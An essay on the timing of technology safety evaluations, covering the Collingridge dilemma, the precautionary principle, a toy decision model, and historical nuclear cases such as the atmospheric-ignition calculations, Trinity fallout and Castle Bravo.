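# Safety evaluation before a technology is built and after its capabilities appear

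## Why the time of a safety evaluation matters

A safety evaluation is a judgement of the harm a technology may cause, made to help decide whether to build, release, restrict or abandon it. Physicists have made such judgements from equations before there was anything to test. Drug companies make them through trials on patients, and health agencies make them by counting illnesses among people who already use a product.

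People learn more about a technology's effects as they build and use it, but the technology usually becomes harder to change because money, jobs and habits come to depend on it. An early evaluation may therefore miss a harm that a later one might describe exactly, but by then it may be too late to prevent much of it.

A pre-development evaluation takes place before anyone builds the technology or, for an AI model, before its main training run. A pre-deployment evaluation tests the finished product before its release to users. Post-market surveillance means watching for harm after release and responding to it.

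### What people can know and change at each stage

| Stage | What people can know | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | What established theory implies, and how similar technologies behaved | Everything, including whether to begin |
| Development | How parts, models and prototypes behave | Design, materials and scale, at the price of redoing work |
| Finished product | Results of tests on the thing itself, under conditions that the testers choose | Whether to release it, to whom and with what safeguards |
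| Limited use | Common failures in ordinary hands | Design faults and instructions; a recall is still cheap |
| Wide use | Rare, slow and cumulative harms, and changes in how people live | Mostly what the law can impose on makers and users who now depend on it |

The history of the motor car shows that studying a technology at one stage may reveal little about its risks at the next. Chesterman recounts in *When to Regulate AI* (2023) that a British Royal Commission studied the risks of cars in 1906, before they came into widespread use. The commissioners thought the main risk was the dust that cars threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions. The commissioners had working cars to inspect, and scientists had already described how carbon dioxide warms the planet, but nobody had a good forecast of how many cars there would be.

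### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, gave this problem its standard form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that society can control a technology early in its life, but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The Collingridge dilemma is now widely cited in debates about new technology. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, for instance, use it to argue for early rules for AI in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025).

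Control becomes harder partly because factories and roads are expensive to replace, but the larger reason is political. The environmental lawyer Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (about 2016), points out that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone. The people who benefit therefore organise to defend what they have, such as a profitable chemical or, for governments, a nuclear weapon. Parson adds a second mechanism, which the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters described for fisheries. Because nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely take, political pressure pushes officials towards the most hopeful estimate. If this is right, better early knowledge would not be enough, because people with something to gain would still interpret the remaining doubt in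 their own favour.

Many writers who cite the dilemma stop there and leave out Collingridge's own answer to it. Collingridge did not put much faith in better forecasts. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he took error to be unavoidable, and concluded that societies should prefer technologies whose errors are cheap to find and cheap to put right. Genus and Stirling set out what this involves:

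- Keep several technical options alive, so that no single one becomes indispensable. Many small power stations leave more room for a change of mind than a few very large ones.
- Prefer a low "control cost", Collingridge's term for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Where nobody can estimate that cost, choose the option with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice proves wrong.
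- Prefer technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people discover and fix a mistake quickly and end up not much worse off than if they had chosen correctly.

Collingridge also listed warning signs that a technology is inflexible: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. One of his examples shows how a technology can become entrenched without anyone intending it. Energy planners fear shortages, so they forecast high demand and build large plants to meet it. Consumers use more energy because it is plentiful, and the forecast comes true. Further expansion then looks safer than smaller or more flexible systems.

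The remedy gives up economies of scale because it relies on small, flexible units. Genus and Stirling also doubt that small steps suffice for problems such as climate change, which seem to call for fast and broad transformation. Trial and error also requires that people survive the errors, and with some technologies they might not survive the first serious one. Collingridge answered that societies ought to avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps, but somebody then has to recognise such decisions beforehand. The remedy therefore still depends on an early evaluation, though an easier one, because engineers can read a project's lead time, unit size and capital cost off its plans long before anyone can say what harm it will do.

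Parson thinks the dilemma is real but less severe than its starkest statements suggest, and supports this with Collingridge's own leading example, civilian nuclear power. Reactors are too complex for anyone to calculate every way they might fail. But there are few of them, competent organisations run them, and almost everyone agrees that they need strict control, so engineers could build in several layers of protection without knowing precisely which failures to expect. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and Parson cites a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from US coal-fired power stations caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone, down from 23,600 in 2004 after regulators tightened controls. Parson concedes that a few decades may be too short a record for judging rare disasters, and that nuclear waste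 and the diversion of material to weapons lack comparable safeguards, but the case still shows that strict control can compensate for not knowing exactly how a technology might fail.

### Three kinds of harm

What an early evaluation can find depends heavily on where the harm comes from.

Engineers can predict some harms from known theory before a technology is built. A new engine burns fuel according to well-understood chemistry, so they can estimate its energy use and exhaust from drawings. According to Parson, most of the successes of environmental regulation over forty years involved new technologies that did harm in familiar ways. Even though these harms were understood, regulation often came late because its opponents won the early political fights.

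However, a harm that can be calculated today may have been impossible for decision-makers to foresee, because the necessary theory did not yet exist. Cars had filled Los Angeles for decades before the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked out in the 1950s how their exhaust turns into photochemical smog. Scientists likewise discovered that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer only after the chemicals were in use. In Parson's survey, nearly all the most contentious environmental disputes of the past half century arose from newly discovered mechanisms like these, which predict delay better than the novelty of the technology does.

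A second kind of harm becomes visible only after the technology is built. It comes from interactions among many parts, so a designer who understands each part may still not foresee it. Aircraft, electrical grids and reactors can all fail this way. A major redesign creates new ways to fail that analysts cannot fully work out on paper, and knowledge improves as operators gain experience with a stable design. Tests on the finished product find many of these faults, but they are much worse at finding failures so rare that most operators never see one.

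The third kind appears only in wide use, because it depends on what large numbers of people do with the technology. Traffic jams are an example, and the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl thought that a good science fiction story should predict them as well as the car. Similarly, when cars use less fuel per mile, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more, which cancels up to a third of the fuel saving. Smartphones changed road safety and adolescent social life in ways that inspecting a handset would not have revealed.

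Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, think researchers could find some of these harms earlier by placing volunteers in simulations of technologies that do not yet exist and measuring what they do. They argue that if psychologists had simulated social media in advance, they might have noticed people comparing themselves unfavourably with others or dwelling on moral outrage. Their main example is their own work on driverless cars. In an online experiment called the Moral Machine, people around the world made more than 40 million choices about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable collision, and this line of research later informed policy recommendations. But the experiment measured only what people wanted from such cars, not how the cars would affect a city. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that effects on land use and commuting are hard to study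 in this way, and that volunteers may be poor at imagining how they would behave in an unfamiliar future.

A single technology can cause all three kinds of problem. Engineers can calculate the exhaust per litre of fuel before a car is built, and they can find a braking fault on a test track, but traffic jams appear only once many cars are on the road.

### The precautionary principle and the charge of paralysis

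If evidence of harm often arrives late, a natural response is to act before the evidence is complete. The precautionary principle makes this a rule, and its versions differ greatly in what they require.

Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. The principle does not oblige anyone to act in a particular case, and it covers only measures that are cost-effective.

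In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin produced a strong form of the precautionary principle. Their statement, printed in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It drops the reference to cost and the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible. It also moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever wants to carry out the activity.

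The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), accepts the weak form as sensible, even a truism, but argues that the strong form gives no guidance. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids the new technology, its regulation, and inaction. A regulator who refuses reactors because they might fail may leave coal plants running, and those also kill people, as the coal figures above show. Sunstein attributes the principle's appeal to habits of thought. People feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature too much, and focus on a vivid danger while ignoring the effects of the alternative.

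Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), replies that Sunstein caricatures the strong principle by taking it to require regulation of any possible risk, even on speculative evidence and at high cost. In Sachs's version, regulation applies by default to activities that pose serious threats, and an activity's proponent can lift it by showing that the risk meets a standard set by the legislature. That standard need not be zero risk and could even be a cost-benefit test. US law already works this way in many areas without causing paralysis. A company may not sell a new drug until regulators approve it, a pesticide maker may have to submit more than 100 studies, and the operator of a large industrial plant has to show by computer modelling that its emissions will stay within air-quality limits.

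The Wingspread text gives some support to both Sachs and Sunstein. The statement calls for an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action", which fits Sachs's reading. But the announcement published with it says that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", which is close to the demand Sunstein attacks. Sachs seems right on the main point, that shifting the burden of proof does not paralyse anyone as long as somebody has said what counts as proof. But the principle then no longer settles how much risk is acceptable, so the legislature has to decide that, and it has to weigh the risks of refusal when it does.

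Sachs's examples all involve risks that can be assessed in advance. The drug and the pesticide already exist, so the applicant can test them, and the plant's emissions can be predicted from known chemistry. But when only the finished technology can reveal a harm, a proponent who must prove safety before development has no evidence to submit, so the same burden of proof may amount to a ban at that stage.

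### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these considerations trade off. It is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real technology.

Suppose that a technology has a 0.9 probability of being harmless and worth 100, and a 0.1 probability of being harmful and worth −500. Building it immediately, with no evaluation and no means of correction, has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Not building it is worth 0.

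An early evaluation costs 10. If the technology is harmful, the evaluation discovers this with probability d, the detectability of the harm, and the developers stop. The expected loss of 50 then shrinks to 50(1 − d), and the early route is worth

90 − 50(1 − d) − 10.

The other route is to build first and watch. Assume, generously, that someone is certain to notice the harm, and that people can avert or undo a share r of it, its correctability. The late route is worth

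90 − 50(1 − r).

The early route is better when detectability (d) exceeds correctability (r) by more than 0.2, which is the cost of the evaluation divided by the expected loss (10/50). If d and r are equal, building and watching is better, because watching costs nothing in this example.

Early evaluations also stop some harmless technologies. Suppose this evaluation stops a tenth of them. That adds a loss of 0.1 × 90 = 9, so the advantage in detection that an early evaluation needs rises from 0.2 to 0.38. These false alarms are easy to overlook, since nobody sees the benefits of a technology that was never built. A halt in one country may not stop the work, either. Chesterman notes that when the United States limited stem cell research in 2001, a main consequence was that its researchers fell behind those abroad.

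A society can evaluate early and also watch afterwards. If people can still correct a share r of what the evaluation missed, doing both is worth 90 − 50(1 − d)(1 − r) − 10. The table leaves out false alarms, which would lower each value in the "early only" and "both" columns by 9.

| Case | d | r | Early only | Late only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to foresee, hard to undo | 0.9 | 0.2 | 75 | 50 | 76 |
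| Middling on both counts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 55 | 65 | 67.5 |
| Hard to foresee, easy to undo | 0.2 | 0.9 | 40 | 85 | 76 |

In the first case, nearly all the value comes from the early evaluation. In the middle case, doing both is slightly better than only watching, but the false alarms would make only watching better. In the last case, the early evaluation wastes money.

The size of the harm also matters. If the harmful outcome is worth −5,000 instead of −500, the expected loss is 500 and the required margin falls to 0.02, or 0.038 with false alarms, so an evaluation only slightly better than later correction is worth doing. But with a harm this large, the early route on its own is better than not building only if d is above 0.84, even without false alarms, and the late route only if r is above 0.82. If people can neither foresee nor undo a very large harm, not building the technology is better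 than either route.

The example is too favorable to late evaluation in one respect, because people may fail to notice a harm or notice it only after much of the damage is done. If the chance of noticing in time is one half, r counts for only half as much.

### The value of waiting

Economists reach a similar result by asking what it is worth to keep a choice open. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this question for the development of wild land. A developer can still build after waiting but cannot restore the land after building. If better information about the land's value will arrive later, building now removes the chance to use it. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should count this loss, now known as option value, against the irreversible option. Option value explains the role of r in the example. If people can undo all of the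 harm, they lose nothing by building first, and as r falls, the case for learning before building grows.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, extends the reasoning to technologies that could transform many industries at once. In its model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to cause a disaster, and industries that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence in its safety grows. If the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage. Without regulation, companies adopt too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage.

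Waiting has this value only if somebody learns something in the meantime, as when physicists finish a calculation or engineers test a prototype. It helps much less with harms that appear only in wide use. After a year without any users, regulators would know little more about these harms than before, and they would learn more from a small release that the makers could still withdraw.

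## The calculations made before the first nuclear tests

In 1942, a small group of physicists was working out how to build an atomic bomb when one of them asked whether exploding it would set fire to the air. As far as they knew, everybody's survival might depend on the answer. Nobody could have corrected a mistake afterwards, so only an evaluation before the first explosion could help. The physicists correctly calculated that the air would not catch fire. Their project's predictions of how powerful its bombs would be and where the radioactive dust would fall were much less accurate.

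### Teller's question

About eight theorists met at Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory. They discussed using a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei and had not yet been built, to set off a larger bomb. The heat from the fission bomb might make the nuclei in a tank of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) fuse and release more energy. Edward Teller asked whether the same heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If each reaction heated the surrounding air enough to start others, fusion would spread around the world. The hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar worry.

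Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told the story in a 1991 interview that Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer thought the possibility terrible and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan. Compton later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the two men concluded that only further experiments could settle the matter.

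Bethe, meanwhile, did the calculation. Two nitrogen nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast or tunnel through the barrier that the repulsion creates. Bethe found fusion "incredibly unlikely" at the temperatures a bomb would produce. Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned from Michigan. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, adds that a runaway fire had looked possible only because Teller had made very pessimistic assumptions.

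Bethe said that Compton never saw this calculation or the more thorough one that followed, and kept worrying about the problem for years.

Stopping the American project would not have removed the danger because, as Ord points out, a German bomb would have been just as able to ignite the air. The German armaments minister, Albert Speer, later wrote that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be certain of controlling a fission reaction, and that Heisenberg gave no final answer.

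### The energy balance in heated air

Teller asked the physicist Emil Konopinski to study the problem more fully. The two reportedly wrote an unpublished paper on it in 1943, but the best-known account is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished it in August 1946, thirteen months after the first nuclear test. The test's scientists could not have relied on the report, although Bethe maintained that its conclusion was already clear by then.

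The three physicists compared how fast hot air gains energy from the fusion of nitrogen nuclei with how fast it loses energy through bremsstrahlung, the X-rays that electrons give off when they swerve past nuclei. Ordinary air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. The reaction can sustain itself only if the gain exceeds the loss.

For each nitrogen nucleus, the gain per second at temperature T is

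G(T) = ½ N⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV.

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre and v is the speed at which two of them approach each other. The cross section, σ, is the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds found at that temperature. The last term, 17.7 million electronvolts, is the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. If L(T) is the loss to radiation, the safety factor is

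S(T) = L(T) / G(T).

As long as S is above 1, the heated air cools down.

Nobody had measured the cross section, σ, for two nitrogen nuclei, so the physicists deliberately overestimated it. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, which gave a cross section of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Experiments that fired neutrons at nitrogen had found cross sections that peaked at about an eighth of a barn. In one version of the calculation, the physicists used 2 barns even for slow collisions, and in the other they reduced the value for slow collisions using George Gamow's formula for the chance of tunnelling through the barrier. They also assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV, and they left out several effects that would have cooled the air.

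Even so, S stayed above 1 at every temperature. It fell as the air got hotter, to around two at about 10 MeV (roughly 100 billion degrees), and the physicists called this fall "disquieting". In a public explanation in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) put the air around an atomic bomb at about one million degrees. At that temperature, fusion between nitrogen nuclei is extremely rare, so the safety factor is enormous.

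No bomb then imaginable could have set the air on fire. It would have had to heat a ball of air nearly 60 metres in radius, because in a smaller ball the fragments of each reaction would escape before giving up their energy. On the physicists' figures, heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. They thought at most 1 per cent would. The first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* by the Los Alamos historian Carr (2021). A very large fire would also cool faster than a small one, because X-rays would pass through more hot air on their way out and take extra energy from its electrons.

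The three physicists still allowed for the "distant probability" that the air might burn in a more complicated way than they had modelled. They also noted that a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactivity. Their argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor, so they called further work "highly desirable".

Other scientists did that work over the next three decades. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke report that the true probability was below the value assumed in 1946. Because of secrecy, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements were wanted. In 1975 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory repeated the calculation by computer, and its director described the results in *LLL Comments on the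 Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). The laboratory simulated a 375-megaton explosion, nearly 18,000 times as large as the first test, in air whose nitrogen had a cross section five times the touching value at high energies. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion. In a model ocean with over 100 times the real amount of deuterium, a 500-megaton explosion gained a further 0.006 per cent in energy from the fuel that burned after the initial flash.

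### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday magazine. According to Kent's account of it in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

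Setting a limit of this kind would have been sensible, because it fixes how much risk is acceptable before anyone knows the answer. But the number seems not to have been based on any calculation. Kent found no estimate of the risk in LA-602, and nothing that could be used to derive one. When Kent asked in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had been blunter in a 1976 letter, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

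It is unclear whether Compton said it. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks the remark is probably genuine, because Compton never publicly corrected it.

By 1976 Bethe had measurements that nobody had in 1945. Teller was less categorical in 1945. That October, he assured the physicist Enrico Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the air, but wrote that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller had a reason to stress the contrast, since it made the hydrogen bomb look safer. But his remark does identify the source of the risk in 1945. The air could not burn if the physics was right, so a meaningful probability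 would have measured the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, and nobody seems to have estimated that.

### The Trinity test

The first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Beforehand, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. The serious doubt was whether the bomb would work. Carr reports that the physicist Norman Ramsey supposedly bet on a yield of zero. Two days before the test, a trial of the bomb's explosive shell without plutonium seemed to have failed, until Bethe rechecked the data. Bethe told Horgan that he worried that morning about a faulty initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction, and that ignition of the air never came to mind.

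Fermi estimated the yield on the spot by dropping scraps of paper and seeing how far the blast moved them. He got 10 kilotons, equivalent to 10,000 tons of TNT. The first chemical analysis of the debris gave about 18 kilotons, more than many of the scientists had expected. The official figure is now 21 kilotons, and Carr cites a recent Los Alamos reassessment of 24.8, give or take 2.

The same people could be certain that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere and quite unsure whether it would explode. They could rule out ignition using general physics, with a huge margin for error, but the explosion depended on dozens of newly invented parts working together.

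A third question was fallout, which Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, two scientists at Los Alamos, predicted fairly well. Some weeks before the test, they warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and that the towns would have to be evacuated. They thought a person there might receive about 22 roentgens (the unit of radiation exposure then in use) within hours, when the safety standard was 0.1 a day. Hirschfelder later recalled that "very few people believed us". The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has collected the relevant papers.

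General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, cared most about secrecy, and an evacuation would attract reporters. James Nolan, a Los Alamos doctor, brought him a plan for monitoring radiation and moving people if necessary. By Nolan's account, Groves asked whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", referring to the owner of a sensationalist newspaper chain. Groves approved the plan only after Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, stepped in. A rehearsal in May had also made the danger look smaller, because when the scientists blew up about 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material, an estimated 98 per cent of that material rose into the sky. About three weeks before the Trinity test, Oppenheimer wrote that no community would receive a serious dose of radiation and that nobody outside the area under the project's control would receive a measurable one.

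The army nevertheless stationed 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles near the hamlet of Bingham, with enough shelter and supplies to keep 450 people for two days. Officials had prepared a press release blaming any evacuation on gas shells in an exploded ammunition dump. The doctors set the exposure limit at 75 roentgens over two weeks and the evacuation threshold at 15 roentgens an hour. (American nuclear workers are now allowed about 5 in a year.) The monitors were to measure only radiation from outside the body, not radiation from what people might breathe in or swallow.

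Joseph Hoffman, the only person with authority to order an evacuation, measured 15 roentgens an hour east of Bingham a few hours after the explosion. He did not order an evacuation, because the high readings came from places thought to be uninhabited. Magee found 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon farther on. A couple named Ratliff and their young grandson lived about a mile from that canyon, but the army's survey of local residents had missed them. The doctors found the family the next day and decided not to move them. They later estimated that the family had received 47 roentgens in two weeks, not counting any fallout they swallowed after rain washed it into their drinking water. No monitors went to Ruidoso, where significant fallout reached a girls' camp.

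A few days later Warren wrote to Groves that the dust had been "potentially a very serious hazard" over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long, and advised holding any future test at least 150 miles from where anyone lived. Warren was more alarmed in a private letter to Nolan, writing, "Boy what a narrow escape." Warren thought many people would have died if the wind had been steady, as the planners had wanted. Instead, shifting winds spread the cloud in several directions.

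The National Cancer Institute did not publish a full study of the doses and the cancers they may have caused until 2020. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the fallout could account for 9.7 per cent of thyroid cancers among the people who lived in New Mexico in 1945, but only 0.3 per cent of all their cancers. More than 70 per cent of the excess cases would have occurred in five counties. The institute's researchers warned that the doses were too uncertain for "firm estimates". An evaluation made 75 years later can use only measurements taken at the time, and in 1945 hardly anyone had measured what people ate, drank and inhaled.

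Hirschfelder and Magee had foreseen the harm from Trinity using a pencil-and-paper estimate, and their warning helped produce an evacuation plan. But the people who drew up the plan did not want to believe the warning, worked in a hurry, and had an incomplete list of whom to protect.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Ord gives the expected yield as 5 megatons, and a caption in the 2025 reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb gives 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

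The mistake concerned the fuel, which contained two isotopes of lithium. Lithium-6 absorbs a neutron and breaks up into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers counted on this reaction and assumed that lithium-7 would contribute nothing. They had removed much of the lithium-7 but left some in. However, the very fast neutrons inside an exploding hydrogen bomb can also break up lithium-7, which produces more tritium. According to Ord, lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6, and American designers later adopted it as a standard fuel.

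The larger explosion spread fallout over a much larger area, including inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. One of the boat's crew died later that year. Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007), in *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, describe Bravo as the cause of the most serious exposures in the Marshall Islands during the 1946 to 1958 testing programme. Between 1993 and 1997 they examined 3,709 islanders born before the test, about 60 per cent of those still alive, and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers, some of which would presumably have developed without the fallout.

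### Whether Bravo casts doubt on the 1942 reasoning

Ord thinks Bravo should make us less comfortable about what happened in 1942. Scientists from the same laboratory made a serious error about fusion reactions, even though by then they knew far more about such reactions and had spent much longer on the calculation. Ord argues that if humanity's survival depends on a calculation, the chance of a major error in it should be below 1 per cent, and that Bravo makes it hard to believe the chance was that low in 1942. The conclusion can be no more reliable than the reasoning behind it, and Ord and two colleagues had earlier turned this point into a formula for judging the safety of particle colliders.

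Bethe died in 2005 and never answered this argument, but his 1946 article gives several reasons for treating ignition as a different kind of question. The nuclei in the heated air would have moved more slowly than the particles physicists routinely studied in laboratories, so the calculation relied on well-tested theory. Bethe also allowed for a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily, and gave it the greatest possible strength. The result was still many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. Finally, stars contain the same elements as air and water, at about 20 million degrees, and take millions or billions of years to consume them. Bethe treated the stars only as supporting evidence because astronomers had derived their internal temperatures from theory.

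I find Bethe's case stronger on the physics. The Bravo designers needed an accurate number, and an error of a factor of three was enough to ruin it. To show that the air would not ignite, the physicists needed only to show that one quantity was smaller than another, and at the temperatures a bomb could reach, the difference was so large that a factor of three would not have mattered. LA-602 also assumed the worst about every reaction the physicists had not measured. The Bravo designers, by contrast, assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing, which was optimistic about the danger to people living downwind. Estimating an upper limit, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did, would have required them to ask what would happen if all the lithium reacted.

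Still, the designers of Bravo dismissed a reaction that mattered, and a large safety margin on one reaction offers no protection against another that nobody has considered. LA-602 acknowledges this problem when it mentions other possible ways of burning. The stars are the best answer to this worry, because they would reveal a dangerous reaction even if no physicist had thought of it. But someone had to check that argument too, and Ord's criticism of how the checking was done seems right to me. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe because they wanted it for their own side in a war. A few people in one country also settled a question that concerned everyone.

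Ord suggests two precautions the project could have taken without breaking secrecy. It could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, including the argument that even a very small remaining risk was too large. It could also have asked a separate team of physicists to analyse the problem from scratch, to see whether they reached the same conclusion for the same reasons.

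A second team would have been more likely than a red team to catch a slip in the calculation, but it might well have shared the first team's mistaken assumptions. If it had used the same data on lithium, it might also have left out lithium-7. A red team would have had more reason to question that omission, but someone in charge would have had to be willing to listen. Hirschfelder and Magee had in effect done a red team's work on fallout, and Groves still had to be persuaded to accept the evacuation plan.

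## Attempts to control nuclear weapons before and after they existed

The physicists who asked whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere could answer the question themselves. Some of them also predicted that the bomb would destroy cities, that other countries would acquire it within years, and that an arms race would follow. They were largely right, but acting on this forecast required people in other laboratories and countries to hold back too, and nearly every attempt to arrange that between 1939 and 1949 failed.

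### Secrecy in 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron striking a nucleus released two more neutrons, each could strike another nucleus, and the energy would multiply. Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed in 1935 that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, quotes Szilard's prediction that action would seem "premature" to many people "until it will be too late". Collingridge's book described this dilemma 45 years later. British physicists were unimpressed, with some reason, because the reactions Szilard then had in mind would not have worked.

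The discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938 raised the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. By March 1939, Szilard and Fermi at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, had found that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. A chain reaction was possible only if each nucleus released enough neutrons, and Szilard wanted to keep the number unpublished. Under his scheme, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi's first response to secrecy was "Nuts!", but he agreed to go along with the majority. Leading British physicists promised support, as did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that the scheme would work.

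Joliot-Curie refused to join the secrecy pact. In February Szilard had written to him, promising to cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions, but weeks passed without a cable. Fermi wrote two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy. A news release also wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already announced the Paris team's main finding. The French wanted to be first, partly to raise money for work on nuclear power, and found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact. They cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

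Joliot-Curie's silence might not have gained much time. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each realized a chain reaction was possible within about a week of one another. Secrecy was more effective for facts that were harder to guess. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper on the route to a bomb through the new element plutonium, which turned out to be the easiest route. Fermi, under pressure, withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists got this measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

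Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord points out, as a reason for doubt, that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal and that the Germans seem not to have noticed. Katja Grace, whose case study of Szilard is the subject of MIRI's *New report* (2015), concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that it fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

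By the summer of 1940, American physicists had, without government help, set up a committee to screen papers on fission before journals printed them. But Soviet scientists noticed that well-known names had disappeared from the journals and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

### The fear of a German bomb

In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out that a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, could be small. They predicted that it would destroy the centre of a big city and that drifting radioactivity might kill people miles downwind (*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*). They thought the likely number of civilian deaths might make it unsuitable for Britain to use.

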